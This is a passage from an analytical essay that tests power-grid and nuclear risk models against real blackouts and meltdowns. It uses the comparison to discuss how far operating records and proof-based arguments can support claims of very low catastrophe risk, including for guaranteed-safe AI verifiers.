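| Continental Europe, 2006 | Not used | E.ON also had a wrong line limit |
| Arizona and southern California, 2011 | Out of scope | One utility's tool had shown an overload |
| Brazil, 2023 | Wrong inputs | Little |
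| Virginia data centres, 2024 and 2025 | Out of scope | No blackout followed, and planners knew of the risk by 2025 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Out of scope, with wrong inputs | The parties dispute the causes, and some data are missing |
| Three verified systems, 2017 | Mostly wrong assumptions or incomplete specifications | Researchers found the bugs by looking for them |
| Amazon, 2025 | Unclear | Amazon has not said whether it modelled the automation |

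Six of these are major blackouts, and in four of them operators or planners were using a model that missed the danger. That proportion is sensitive to how individual blackouts are classified. It falls to three of six if the 2011 blackout is moved to "not used" because of the unwatched display, or rises to five of six if the 2006 blackout is moved to "wrong inputs" instead.

The choice of cases matters even more. The 1996 and 2023 blackouts are well known among engineers partly because the models were wrong, so including them biases the count toward model error. Without them, a model missed the danger in two of the remaining four blackouts, or in only one if the 2011 blackout is also reclassified. Keith Bell, a power systems engineer quoted by UKERC, estimates that one or two major outages happen worldwide each year, which implies perhaps 30 to 60 since 1996. The six here are among the largest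 and most thoroughly investigated. Other outages, such as the Texas power cuts of 2021, began with a shortage of generation and fit the classification poorly.

A count of failures also can't measure how good the models are. Suppose contingency analysis detected 99 of every 100 dangerous conditions, and operators acted on every warning. The only blackouts would come from conditions the analysis missed, so the model would be at fault in all of them despite being very good. If operators started ignoring half the warnings, the model would be at fault in only about 2 percent of blackouts, although it would be no better and blackouts would be about 50 times as common.

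The two blackouts in which nobody used the model happened in 2003 and 2006. In the two most recent blackouts, operators were relying on their analysis. Six blackouts are too few to establish a trend, but this is the pattern to expect if operators have become better at running their checks while the checks still leave things out.

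## Have calculated failure probabilities matched what happened?

Contingency analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, so a blackout can show only that one answer was wrong. Other infrastructure models estimate the probability or expected frequency of failure, as a verifier for guaranteed safe AI would, and researchers can compare those estimates with the record. Two kinds have a long enough history to be worth checking: the calculations planners use to decide how many power stations a region needs, and those nuclear engineers use to estimate meltdown risk.

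### One day in ten years

If a region has too few working power stations when demand is high, operators have to cut off some customers. Planners in most of North America aim to limit such cutoffs to an average of no more than one day in ten years. According to EPRI's *Regional Standards*, they have used this target for decades, and meeting it generally takes a reserve of more than 10 percent above expected peak demand. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2024) says the target influences billions of dollars of investment.

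Regions interpret the "one day in ten years" standard for power shortages differently. Some allow one day with a shortage in ten years, while others allow 24 hours of shortage over the same period, or 2.4 hours a year. A four-hour shortage uses up the decade's allowance under the first interpretation, but the second allows six of them. Neither interpretation limits how much power can be missing during a shortage.

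*Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) describes the standard calculation. Planners estimate how often each generating unit breaks down and combine these rates into a table that gives the probability of losing any given amount of total capacity. They compare the table with the range of expected demand to get the probabilities of a shortage, then add these up over the year.

This procedure assumes that units break down independently of one another and that total available capacity is independent of demand. According to the 2026 paper, the first assumption is "defensible to a first approximation", subject to corrections for shared causes, but the second no longer holds when wind and solar supply much of the power. Severe cold undermines both assumptions, because it makes power stations fail just when people need more heating.

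Suppose a small grid has ten units of 100 MW each and a constant demand of 650 MW. Each unit is out of service 5 percent of the time, and there is a shortage whenever four or more are out together. If breakdowns are independent, the probability of a shortage is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{10-k}\approx 0.001,$$

or about nine hours a year.

Now suppose that severe cold, in 1 percent of hours, raises each unit's chance of being out to 40 percent. To keep the average at 5 percent, the chance in all other hours must be about 4.6 percent. Four or more units are then out together 62 percent of the time in severe cold and 0.08 percent of the time otherwise. The overall probability is

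$$0.01\times 0.62+0.99\times 0.0008\approx 0.007,$$

or about 61 hours a year, nearly seven times as many.

An engineer who checked each unit separately would find the same 5 percent average in both cases. The error also grows with the size of the shortage. If breakdowns were independent, six or more units would be out together for one hour in about 41 years. With the cold spells, they would be out together for about 15 hours every year, which is about 600 times as much. A model that is moderately wrong about ordinary shortages can therefore be useless for the worst ones.

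### Do power stations really fail together?

Murphy, Apt and colleagues (2018), in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America*, tested the assumption that generating units break down independently, using more than two million event records from about 8,000 units from 2012 to 2015. They reconstructed how much capacity was out of service in each hour. They then shuffled each unit's history separately, in blocks of time, which kept its own pattern of breakdowns but removed any correlation with other units. They repeated this a thousand times to estimate how much capacity would be out at once if breakdowns were independent.

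In six of the eight regions studied, actual losses exceeded the range that contained 99 percent of the simulations. In four of those six, including the region that covers most of Texas, the excess was large enough to matter for the one-in-ten target. When Hurricane Sandy and the very cold January of 2014 were excluded, five regions still had connected failures, and in three of them, again including the Texas region, the failures mattered for the target. The number of regions where the target was affected is the better guide, because a region could fail the basic test by going slightly outside the range at a single point.

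The largest losses were far greater than independent failures would be expected to produce. In a region covering parts of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, unplanned outages peaked at 22.6 percent of capacity, four times their average. If the region's more than 1,400 units failed independently, the share of capacity out of service would almost never differ from the average by more than a few percentage points.

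Murphy and colleagues found little evidence of connected failures in the western region, but they studied only four years. A blackout there in September 2011, before the study period, removed about 7,000 MW of generation, more than any event in those four years.

### Texas in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, expected to have 49.8 percent more capacity than it needed at the normal peak in the winter of 2020–21, compared with a reference level of 13.8 percent. It also calculated what would happen in harsher conditions. The table compares its worst published case with the findings of the official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

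| | ERCOT's worst case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate of demand without the cuts) |
| Generation out of service | 13,953 MW | About 34,000 MW, averaged over two days |
| Result | 1,352 MW to spare | 20,000 MW of customers cut off at the worst point |

More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. As power stations failed, the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW more generation from disconnecting automatically. Losing it could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

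The two outage figures are not quite comparable, because the 34,000 MW includes frozen wind turbines and ERCOT's worst case assumed no shortage of wind. In a separate ERCOT scenario, low wind removed 5,279 MW. Adding that to the worst case raises the lost generation to 19,232 MW and turns the small surplus into a deficit of 3,927 MW. ERCOT's figures therefore implied blackouts if low wind coincided with the other worst-case conditions, but ERCOT did not include that combination. The deficit would still have been a fifth of the actual cuts.

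ERCOT did not say how likely its scenarios were, so the storm did not refute a stated probability. But ERCOT had set the outage figure at the 95th percentile of what it expected, and it based its typical outages on the three previous winters, which did not include the 2011 freeze. A percentile estimated from mild winters cannot be used to tell how much higher outages might be in a severe one.

The failures had shared causes. Across Texas and the neighbouring states the inquiry covered, freezing caused 44 percent of outages and other losses of output, and fuel problems caused 31 percent, mostly because gas supplies failed. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. Planners also had misleading information about individual plants, since 81 percent of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. Even with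 a perfect weather forecast, planners relying on those limits would have predicted too few failures.

Before the storm, inspectors had typically visited 75 to 80 generating units a year to check their preparations for winter, and ERCOT had seen less capacity fail from frozen instruments in cold weather.

The frequency of blackouts in Texas is consistent with the one-in-ten target. Freezes forced blackouts in 2011 and 2021. If shortages occurred independently and averaged one a decade, the chance of two or more in 11 years would be about 30 percent. Two are even less surprising here because the period was chosen to begin and end with a blackout. The 2021 blackout was surprising for its size, which the target does not cover. ESIG argues that planning criteria need to cover more than a capacity shortfall at one point in time.

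### Were the models and standards corrected?

ERCOT's assessment for winter 2021–22 added more extreme scenarios, but its base case again drew on the three most recent winters and left out the second half of February 2021 because of the storm's "exceptional impact". ERCOT had reason not to simply repeat the 2021 figures, since owners were protecting their plants better. Still, removing the worst two weeks discards the best evidence about how units fail together.

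The new extreme scenarios were also milder than the storm. S&P Global (2021) reported a worst-case demand of 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW less than in February 2021, and People Newspapers reported worst-case outages of about 10,000 to 19,000 MW. But S&P Global noted that four of the nine scenarios could now require rotating blackouts. MyRGV's *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable* reported that, according to the following winter's assessment, the grid could be 9,000 MW or more short in extreme weather.

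That December, Winter Storm Elliott struck the eastern half of the country. According to slides from FERC (2023), unplanned outages reached 90,500 MW, or 13 percent of the resources expected on the US part of the eastern grid. This was the fifth time in 11 years that cold-weather breakdowns had threatened the reliability of a large grid. Operators in the Southeast cut more than 5,000 MW of customer demand, according to FERC. Although more generation was lost than in Texas, operators cut much less demand because the eastern grid is far larger.

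FERC found that nearly 80 percent of the generating units failed at temperatures above their documented minimum, almost the same proportion as in the 2021 inquiry. That inquiry had recommended mandatory standards requiring owners to protect vulnerable components, adapt plants to specified temperatures and account for wind and precipitation. After Elliott, FERC was still calling for the revisions to be completed, so the repeated failure is evidence that the correction was slow, not that it didn't work.

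Planners have improved the models too. Murphy, Sowell and Apt built one in which units can fail and recover together. According to slides on the related research, published by the National Academies, extreme temperatures explain many of the connected failures in 23 years of data from PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia, and a model using temperature predicts its outages well. The earlier study had found little benefit in giving each unit a separate breakdown rate for each season, so a few very cold days apparently matter more than a cold season.

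PJM now uses a simple method to account for plants failing together. Graf explains in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM* that the operator takes a simulated day's temperature, finds past days in the same temperature band, and copies the fleet's performance from one of them. If frozen pipes and a gas shortage disabled many plants that day, those plants also fail together in the simulation, without anyone having to specify the cause. But the model can't simulate a fleet-wide failure worse than any in the historical sample.

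Recent winters have gone better, as NERC's figures for 2024 and 2025 showed. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought record cold to much of the eastern United States. According to *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026), the storm caused widespread generator failures, and strained gas supplies in the Northeast led the Department of Energy to issue an emergency order. Yet operators avoided planned blackouts that winter.

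This is good evidence that the industry has become better at handling cold, but weaker evidence that the new probabilities are right, because owners were protecting their plants better at the same time as planners changed their models. The records used in the 2026 paper also give generators' locations only by state, which is too coarse to match each failure to the temperature at the plant.

### How do engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown?

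A nuclear risk assessment starts with a list of events that could begin an accident, such as losing power from the grid. For each one, engineers draw an *event tree*, which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. They find the probability of each branch with a *fault tree*, which breaks the system's failure down into combinations of failed parts. Multiplying the frequency of the first event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in serious fuel damage gives the *core damage frequency*, in accidents per reactor-year.

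Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a one-in-ten chance of not restoring power in time. The frequency of this sequence is

$$0.05\times 0.02\times 0.02\times 0.1=2\times 10^{-6},$$

or one accident in 500,000 years. Now add one chance in 500 that a single fault, such as contaminated fuel, disables both generators. The frequency rises to $1.2\times 10^{-5}$, six times as high, and the shared fault accounts for most of it.

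Early assessments sometimes ignored faults that could disable several systems at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reports that General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe in 1966 by multiplying the failure probabilities of three subsystems, each expected to fail once in a hundred years. Modern assessments include shared faults, but analysts have to think of them and estimate their probability. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion.

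### Calculated and observed meltdown rates

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a 2016 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues collected recent calculations of accident rates for 61 American reactors. The rates ranged from 0.04 to 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years and averaged 0.5. Calculated rates for new designs were much lower, between 0.0004 and 0.02.

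Accident rates estimated from actual accidents are higher than the calculated ones. Siu and colleagues reviewed several such estimates, including two by Cochran, one by Kaiser, and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years. Raju counted eight accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima.

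| Estimate, worldwide | Accidents counted | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, including experimental reactors | 8 |
| Raju | 8 | 5.2 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6, with three at Fukushima | 4 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 3.9 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Not listed | 2.7 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4, with three at Fukushima | 2 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3, counting Fukushima once | 2 |

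These rates are four to 16 times the average calculated for American reactors. The accident counts stop in 2012 or earlier, and including the years since then, which have had no meltdowns, would lower the rates by roughly a quarter.

### Is the comparison fair?

With so few accidents, bad luck might explain the gap. The table below gives the probability of at least as many accidents as occurred, for Raju's 15,247 reactor-years and two assumed average frequencies. The lower frequency is the recent American average, and the higher is the American average from studies in the 1990s.

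| Assumed rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Expected accidents | Chance of six or more | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 7,000 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 20% |

Bad luck is a reasonable explanation if only the three severe accidents count and the older, higher calculation applies, but a poor one if all six accident sites count. Whether to count the smaller accidents is debatable. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, for instance, about 50 kilograms of fuel melted.

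The calculations for American reactors are harder to fault on American evidence alone. American reactors had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. A rate of 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years would give a 17 percent chance of at least one meltdown in that time. Siu and colleagues put the true American rate between 0.1 and 8 per 10,000, a range wide enough to include the calculated average.

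Raju is right to count Fukushima as three accidents when estimating how many reactors melt down per reactor-year, because all three reactors contributed to the years of operation. But Fukushima should count once when judging whether the gap could be bad luck, because the probabilities in the table assume that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

Siu and colleagues object more fundamentally to treating the world's reactors as interchangeable. Calculated frequencies vary more than tenfold within the United States, and designs and regulation vary even more between countries. Nobody had calculated a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 for Chernobyl, so that accident can't show that the American figure is wrong. This objection is sound against any precise claim about how wrong the calculations are. But if each type of reactor has to be judged separately, then, as Downer points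 out, no single type has enough experience to check its calculated frequency.

The same objection weakens Raju's most dramatic result. Raju compared the accident record with the manufacturers' figures for new designs, such as 0.007 per 10,000 for the French EPR, and found a vanishingly small probability that those figures were right. But the accidents happened at older reactors. Raju therefore also tried a model in which safety improved with experience, and the probability that the manufacturer's figure was right was still no more than about one in 100 billion for each new design.

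That model allowed at most a fiftyfold improvement. If the accident rate fell smoothly by that much over the industry's whole experience, the current rate would be about 8 percent of the historical average, or 0.3 per 10,000. This is over 40 times the figure for the EPR, so the limit on improvement largely determined the result. The old record gives good reason to doubt that designers can know frequencies this small, but it can't show that a new design is no safer.

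Evidence on whether nuclear safety has improved is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no effect of learning from past accidents, depending on which database they used. ISHN, a trade magazine, reports that a University of Sussex and ETH Zurich study of more than 200 nuclear accidents found that they had become substantially less frequent, but mainly because moderate to large accidents had become rarer. The researchers still thought that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

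Defenders of the calculations can also point out that many left out external hazards. The first major American assessment, published in 1975, gave a rate of about 0.5 per 10,000 but did not quantify the risk from earthquakes, internal fires or floods. A meltdown caused by a tsunami does not prove wrong a calculation that covers only equipment failures. But people living near a reactor need to know the total risk, and a figure that excludes a hazard is only a lower bound on it.

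### Which way do the errors lean?

Estimates for individual parts have held up well. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates used in nuclear assessments generally agree with operating experience, which is expected because engineers derive the rates from that experience. Calculated and observed reliability also agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of whole safety system compared, and there was too little data on the fifth. Some errors overstated the risk, as when experts in early assessments estimated that accidents would begin more often than later statistics supported.

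When the calculated failure probability of a whole system is wrong, it tends to be too low. An engineer can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate of a pump, but leaving out a route to disaster can only lower the calculated total. Treating breakdowns as independent usually makes large failures seem less likely than they are. EPRI's *Exploring the Impacts of Extreme Events, Natural Gas Fuel and Other Contingencies* says that the industry's planning methods tend to understate the probability of disruptions that affect several units at once.

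A large reserve can hide this optimism. PJM bought a reserve of 26.6 percent for 2018–19. Carnegie Mellon University, summarizing research that accounted for the effect of temperature on breakdowns, says that buying capacity by the month or season could have reduced the reserve to 22.9 percent. *1-in-10 standard*, an article in Public Utilities Fortnightly, calls the one-in-ten criterion "highly conservative" for setting reserves. A planner may hold more capacity than an ordinary year requires and still underestimate the worst storm.

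Engineers do correct omissions once they know about them. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, they developed detailed models of fire. Assessments later began to include shutdown and low-power operation after a French study, rather than an accident, showed that the risk in those states could rival the risk at full power. The average calculated frequency for American reactors has halved since the 1990s, partly because owners improved the plants and partly because analysts changed the models.

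Each winter provides some evidence of whether a revised model of power station failures is right. But for American reactors, current calculations imply about one core-damage accident in 200 years across the whole fleet, so it will take a very long time to learn from experience whether the latest revision was right. The published uncertainty ranges do not solve this problem, because although they often span a factor of ten or more, they typically cover only uncertainty about the numbers in the model and not the chance that it leaves something out.

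The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids some of the difficulty by using the calculations to compare options. If engineers use the same model to calculate the core damage frequency before and after a proposed change, many of the model's errors affect both figures and partly cancel in the difference. The errors do not cancel this way when engineers compare a calculated risk with a fixed limit.

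## How much can a good record prove about a rare catastrophe?

When a calculated risk has to meet a fixed limit, the calculation needs support from outside evidence. The operating record is the obvious source, but a long record without a catastrophe proves less than it seems to.

Suppose a grid has the same probability $p$ of collapsing in every year, and one year has no effect on the next. The chance of $n$ years without a collapse is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

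$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Sixty years without a collapse are therefore consistent with a collapse rate as high as 5 percent a year, or one every 20 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show it. A single collapse during those sixty years would raise the upper bound to about 8 percent a year. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours, the convention for an airliner's critical systems, takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

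The bound means that a grid with a rate above 5 percent would have had less than one chance in 20 of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 5 percent. To get a probability about the future, an assessor needs the Bayesian approach, which also requires stating what they believed before seeing the record.

### What testing alone can support

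Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a Bayesian with no useful prior belief should conclude from a clean record. If a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, its chance of running for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A grid that has run for sixty years without a catastrophic failure has a 98 percent chance of avoiding one for the next year, an 86 percent chance for the next decade, and an even chance for the next sixty years. To have an even chance of avoiding one for the next billion hours, it would need a record of a billion hours without one.

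Strong prior beliefs change the answer, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on those beliefs. Suppose an assessor can test a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the assessor must have believed before the test that the program had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failing.

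They found similar limits on other kinds of evidence. A development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has about a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time, if nothing else is known about it. Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as it goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

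Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Faster testing can help in special cases. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Engineers could likewise run a simulated grid through centuries of operation in a short time. But the simulation depends on a model of the grid, so the result would mostly be evidence about the model. Littlewood and Strigini later accepted, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing had made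 very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that doubts about the test equipment then limit what the tests can support.

None of this rules out extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini cited American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. They argued that nobody could have known such a system was that reliable before it had seen a great deal of use.

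### Adding what engineers already know

Grid engineers know something before they look at the record. Later researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to use such knowledge without overstating it. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate meets a goal. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that least supports the assessor's claim.

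Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is no higher than a goal $g$, and let $b$ be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After $n$ miles without a fatality, the least confidence the assessor can have that the true rate is no higher than $b$ is

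$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

This worst case places all of the assessor's doubt just above $b$, where clean miles remove it most slowly.

Zhao and colleagues set $b$ at the American rate for human drivers, about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Under the $3/n$ rule, it takes 275 million clean miles to show with 95 percent confidence that a car's rate is no higher. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million, but one who starts at 10 percent needs 476 million. No number of clean miles can justify a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that it is.

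The same formula applies to grids. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident, before considering the record, that the chance of collapse is at most one in 10,000 a year. Sixty years without a collapse would raise their confidence that the chance is at most 1 percent a year from at least 90 percent to at least 94 percent. If they had started at 10 percent, they would end at 17 percent. Their final confidence depends far more on the engineering evidence behind the starting figure than on the record. For grids, much of that evidence comes from models, so at this level of risk the record is only a weak check on those models.

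Changes to the system weaken the record further. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an older version of the car has driven 69 million clean miles. The new version needs no further testing if it is certain to be no more dangerous than the old one. It needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if confidence in that is 99 percent, and about 170 million if confidence is 80 percent. Grid owners face the same problem whenever they connect large solar farms or data centres, because the old record comes from a somewhat different grid.

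These calculations also treat each mile or year as independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when an assessor doubts this, a perfect record in some cases justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This can happen because a system whose failures come in rare, dense clusters will usually have a clean record, while a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

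An assumption that is cautious for one claim can be optimistic for another, because the least favourable prior belief depends on the exact claim (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that records which list failures without their type can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Many blackout reports are too vague to show whether a cascade was involved.

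### When the model might be wrong at any step

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for an imperfect world model, a policy proved safe stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the maximum chance of a model error at each step. With a check every five minutes, a year has 105,120 steps. To guarantee at least a 99 percent chance of staying safe all year, $\epsilon$ has to be below about one in ten million.

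By the $3/n$ rule, supporting such a small $\epsilon$ from experience alone takes about 31 million steps without a model error, or roughly 300 years. Shorter steps wouldn't reduce that time. One-minute steps would provide five times as many observations a year, but $\epsilon$ would also have to be five times smaller. Combining records from several grids could reduce the number of years needed, provided the grids were similar.

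The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The bound holds at every step.** The chance of an error has to stay below $\epsilon$ however stressed the grid is, provided no error has occurred so far. An average over calm and stormy days is not enough. The steps don't have to be independent, and if errors cluster, a given average rate spoils fewer years. But clustering makes $\epsilon$ harder to estimate, because a clean record may only mean that no severe storm has come.
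- **"Wrong" means that the real grid does something the model ruled out.** In the three-line grid, every measurement agreed with the false rating until a line failed. Counting disagreements on ordinary days would have given an $\epsilon$ of zero.
- **The controller stays where the estimate applies.** A new controller may run the grid in states that operators used to avoid, where the model is less accurate. The problem is worse if the controller searches for errors in the model.
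- **The proof is correct and absolute.** If it shows only that the policy is safe with 99.9 percent probability, the remaining 0.1 percent adds to the risk.

The formula is cautious in treating every model error as a disaster, since most are probably harmless. It also handles a permanent flaw poorly, because it counts the flaw at every step instead of once. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a model contains a permanent flaw that would show up at the first step. The chance of a year without a model error is then 99.9 percent. But setting $\epsilon$ to one in a thousand and applying the formula to the year's 105,120 steps gives a guarantee of practically zero.

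### What if the safety argument is unsound?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide such a calculation. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

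Suppose a proof puts the risk at one in a billion. It has one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is a thousand times higher than the proof's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. A new proof that put the risk at one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1 percent.

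A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but biomedical papers are an imperfect guide to engineering proofs.

An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in its calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model failed even though experts understood the theory. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

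Computer-checked proofs can almost eliminate errors in calculation, but they don't make the theory or the model more accurate. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.9999, the model is adequate with probability 0.999, and the calculation is correct with probability 0.9999. The argument then has a 0.12 percent chance of being unsound. A perfect proof checker would reduce that to 0.11 percent.

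Ord and colleagues argue that doubt should tend to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because it has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They accept that doubt should push ordinary probabilities down as often as up. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right is enough to raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

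### Could the risk stay tiny even if the argument fails?

The best reply to Ord and colleagues is that $P(X\mid \text{not }A)$, the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, may still be very low. A mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge fall. Littlewood and Strigini likewise noted that, even if we knew a proof was wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very high to very low. If catastrophe is extremely unlikely whether or not the argument is sound, the second term in the formula hardly matters.

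One of Ord and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. Physicists had calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had less than two chances in a billion a year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation relied partly on the survival of planets and stars so far. Five years after the accelerator started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe the destruction of their own planet, so survival was weaker evidence than the physicists had assumed. The original argument was flawed, but the corrected one gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year.

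But a tiny $P(X\mid \text{not }A)$ also needs evidence. If a proof has one chance in a thousand of being unsound, keeping the total near one in a billion requires $P(X\mid \text{not }A)$ to be no more than about one in a million. Sixty years without a catastrophe can't support a figure that low. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, a newer accelerator near Geneva. Even if its safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, and society accepted 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument.

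A second safety argument could supply the missing evidence. Suppose each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe when both are unsound is also one in a thousand. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are unsound in one case in a million, which adds one in a billion to the probability of catastrophe. But if a flaw in the first argument means a one-in-ten chance that the second is flawed too, perhaps because both rely on the same data, the added probability is one in ten million. A second safeguard therefore helps most when it has little in common with the first, as with a grid's defence plan that disconnects customers whatever the model predicts, though such plans can also fail, as Spain's did in 2025.

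The risk also grows the longer people rely on the argument. A false assumption about generators might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a blackout on any given day. If nobody corrects it for a year, and the daily risks are independent, the chance of at least one blackout rises to 31 percent.

Trust in an argument can also make its failure more dangerous. Operators who believe a model may load lines more heavily or keep fewer generators running, as Red Eléctrica did on the day of the Spanish blackout. If the proof is mistaken, acting on it can weaken the grid. Engineers who claim that $P(X\mid \text{not }A)$ is tiny therefore have to show that safety margins will remain after people start relying on the proof.

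Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call for risk assessments to include the chance that the assessment is wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where earlier assurances were badly mistaken. In slides for a June workshop, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, while the other 10 percent have one in a hundred flights. A passenger on a brand-new model would then face a risk of up to about one in a thousand. Operating experience can reduce the part of the risk that comes from doubt about the assessment.

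A thousand safe flights would practically rule out an accident rate of one in a hundred, but not a much lower rate. If the rate in the bad case could be anything, the passenger's risk after those flights is highest when that rate is about one in a thousand, and is then about one in 25,000. For a grid, 90 percent confidence in the safety argument and sixty years without a catastrophe leave a risk of up to about one in 1,500 for the next year, even if a sound argument means no risk at all. This limit is much lower than the record alone could establish, but still far above one in a billion.

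*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system gradually, so that safe operation on a small scale can justify wider use. This limits the harm from an early failure only if a small deployment cannot cause a large accident.

### Evidence that does not require a disaster

Near misses are an attractive source of evidence because they are much more common than disasters. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, lists them alongside tests and field data as evidence for safety claims, since it is impractical to assess the risk of rare catastrophes from mileage alone.

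Simply counting near misses adds little to a record of years without a collapse. Suppose a grid has ten dangerous voltage swings a year, and none of the 600 over sixty years has led to a collapse. By the $3/n$ rule, each swing has at most a 0.5 percent chance of causing one. Ten swings a year then give a risk of up to 5 percent a year, the same bound that the rule gives for sixty years without a collapse.

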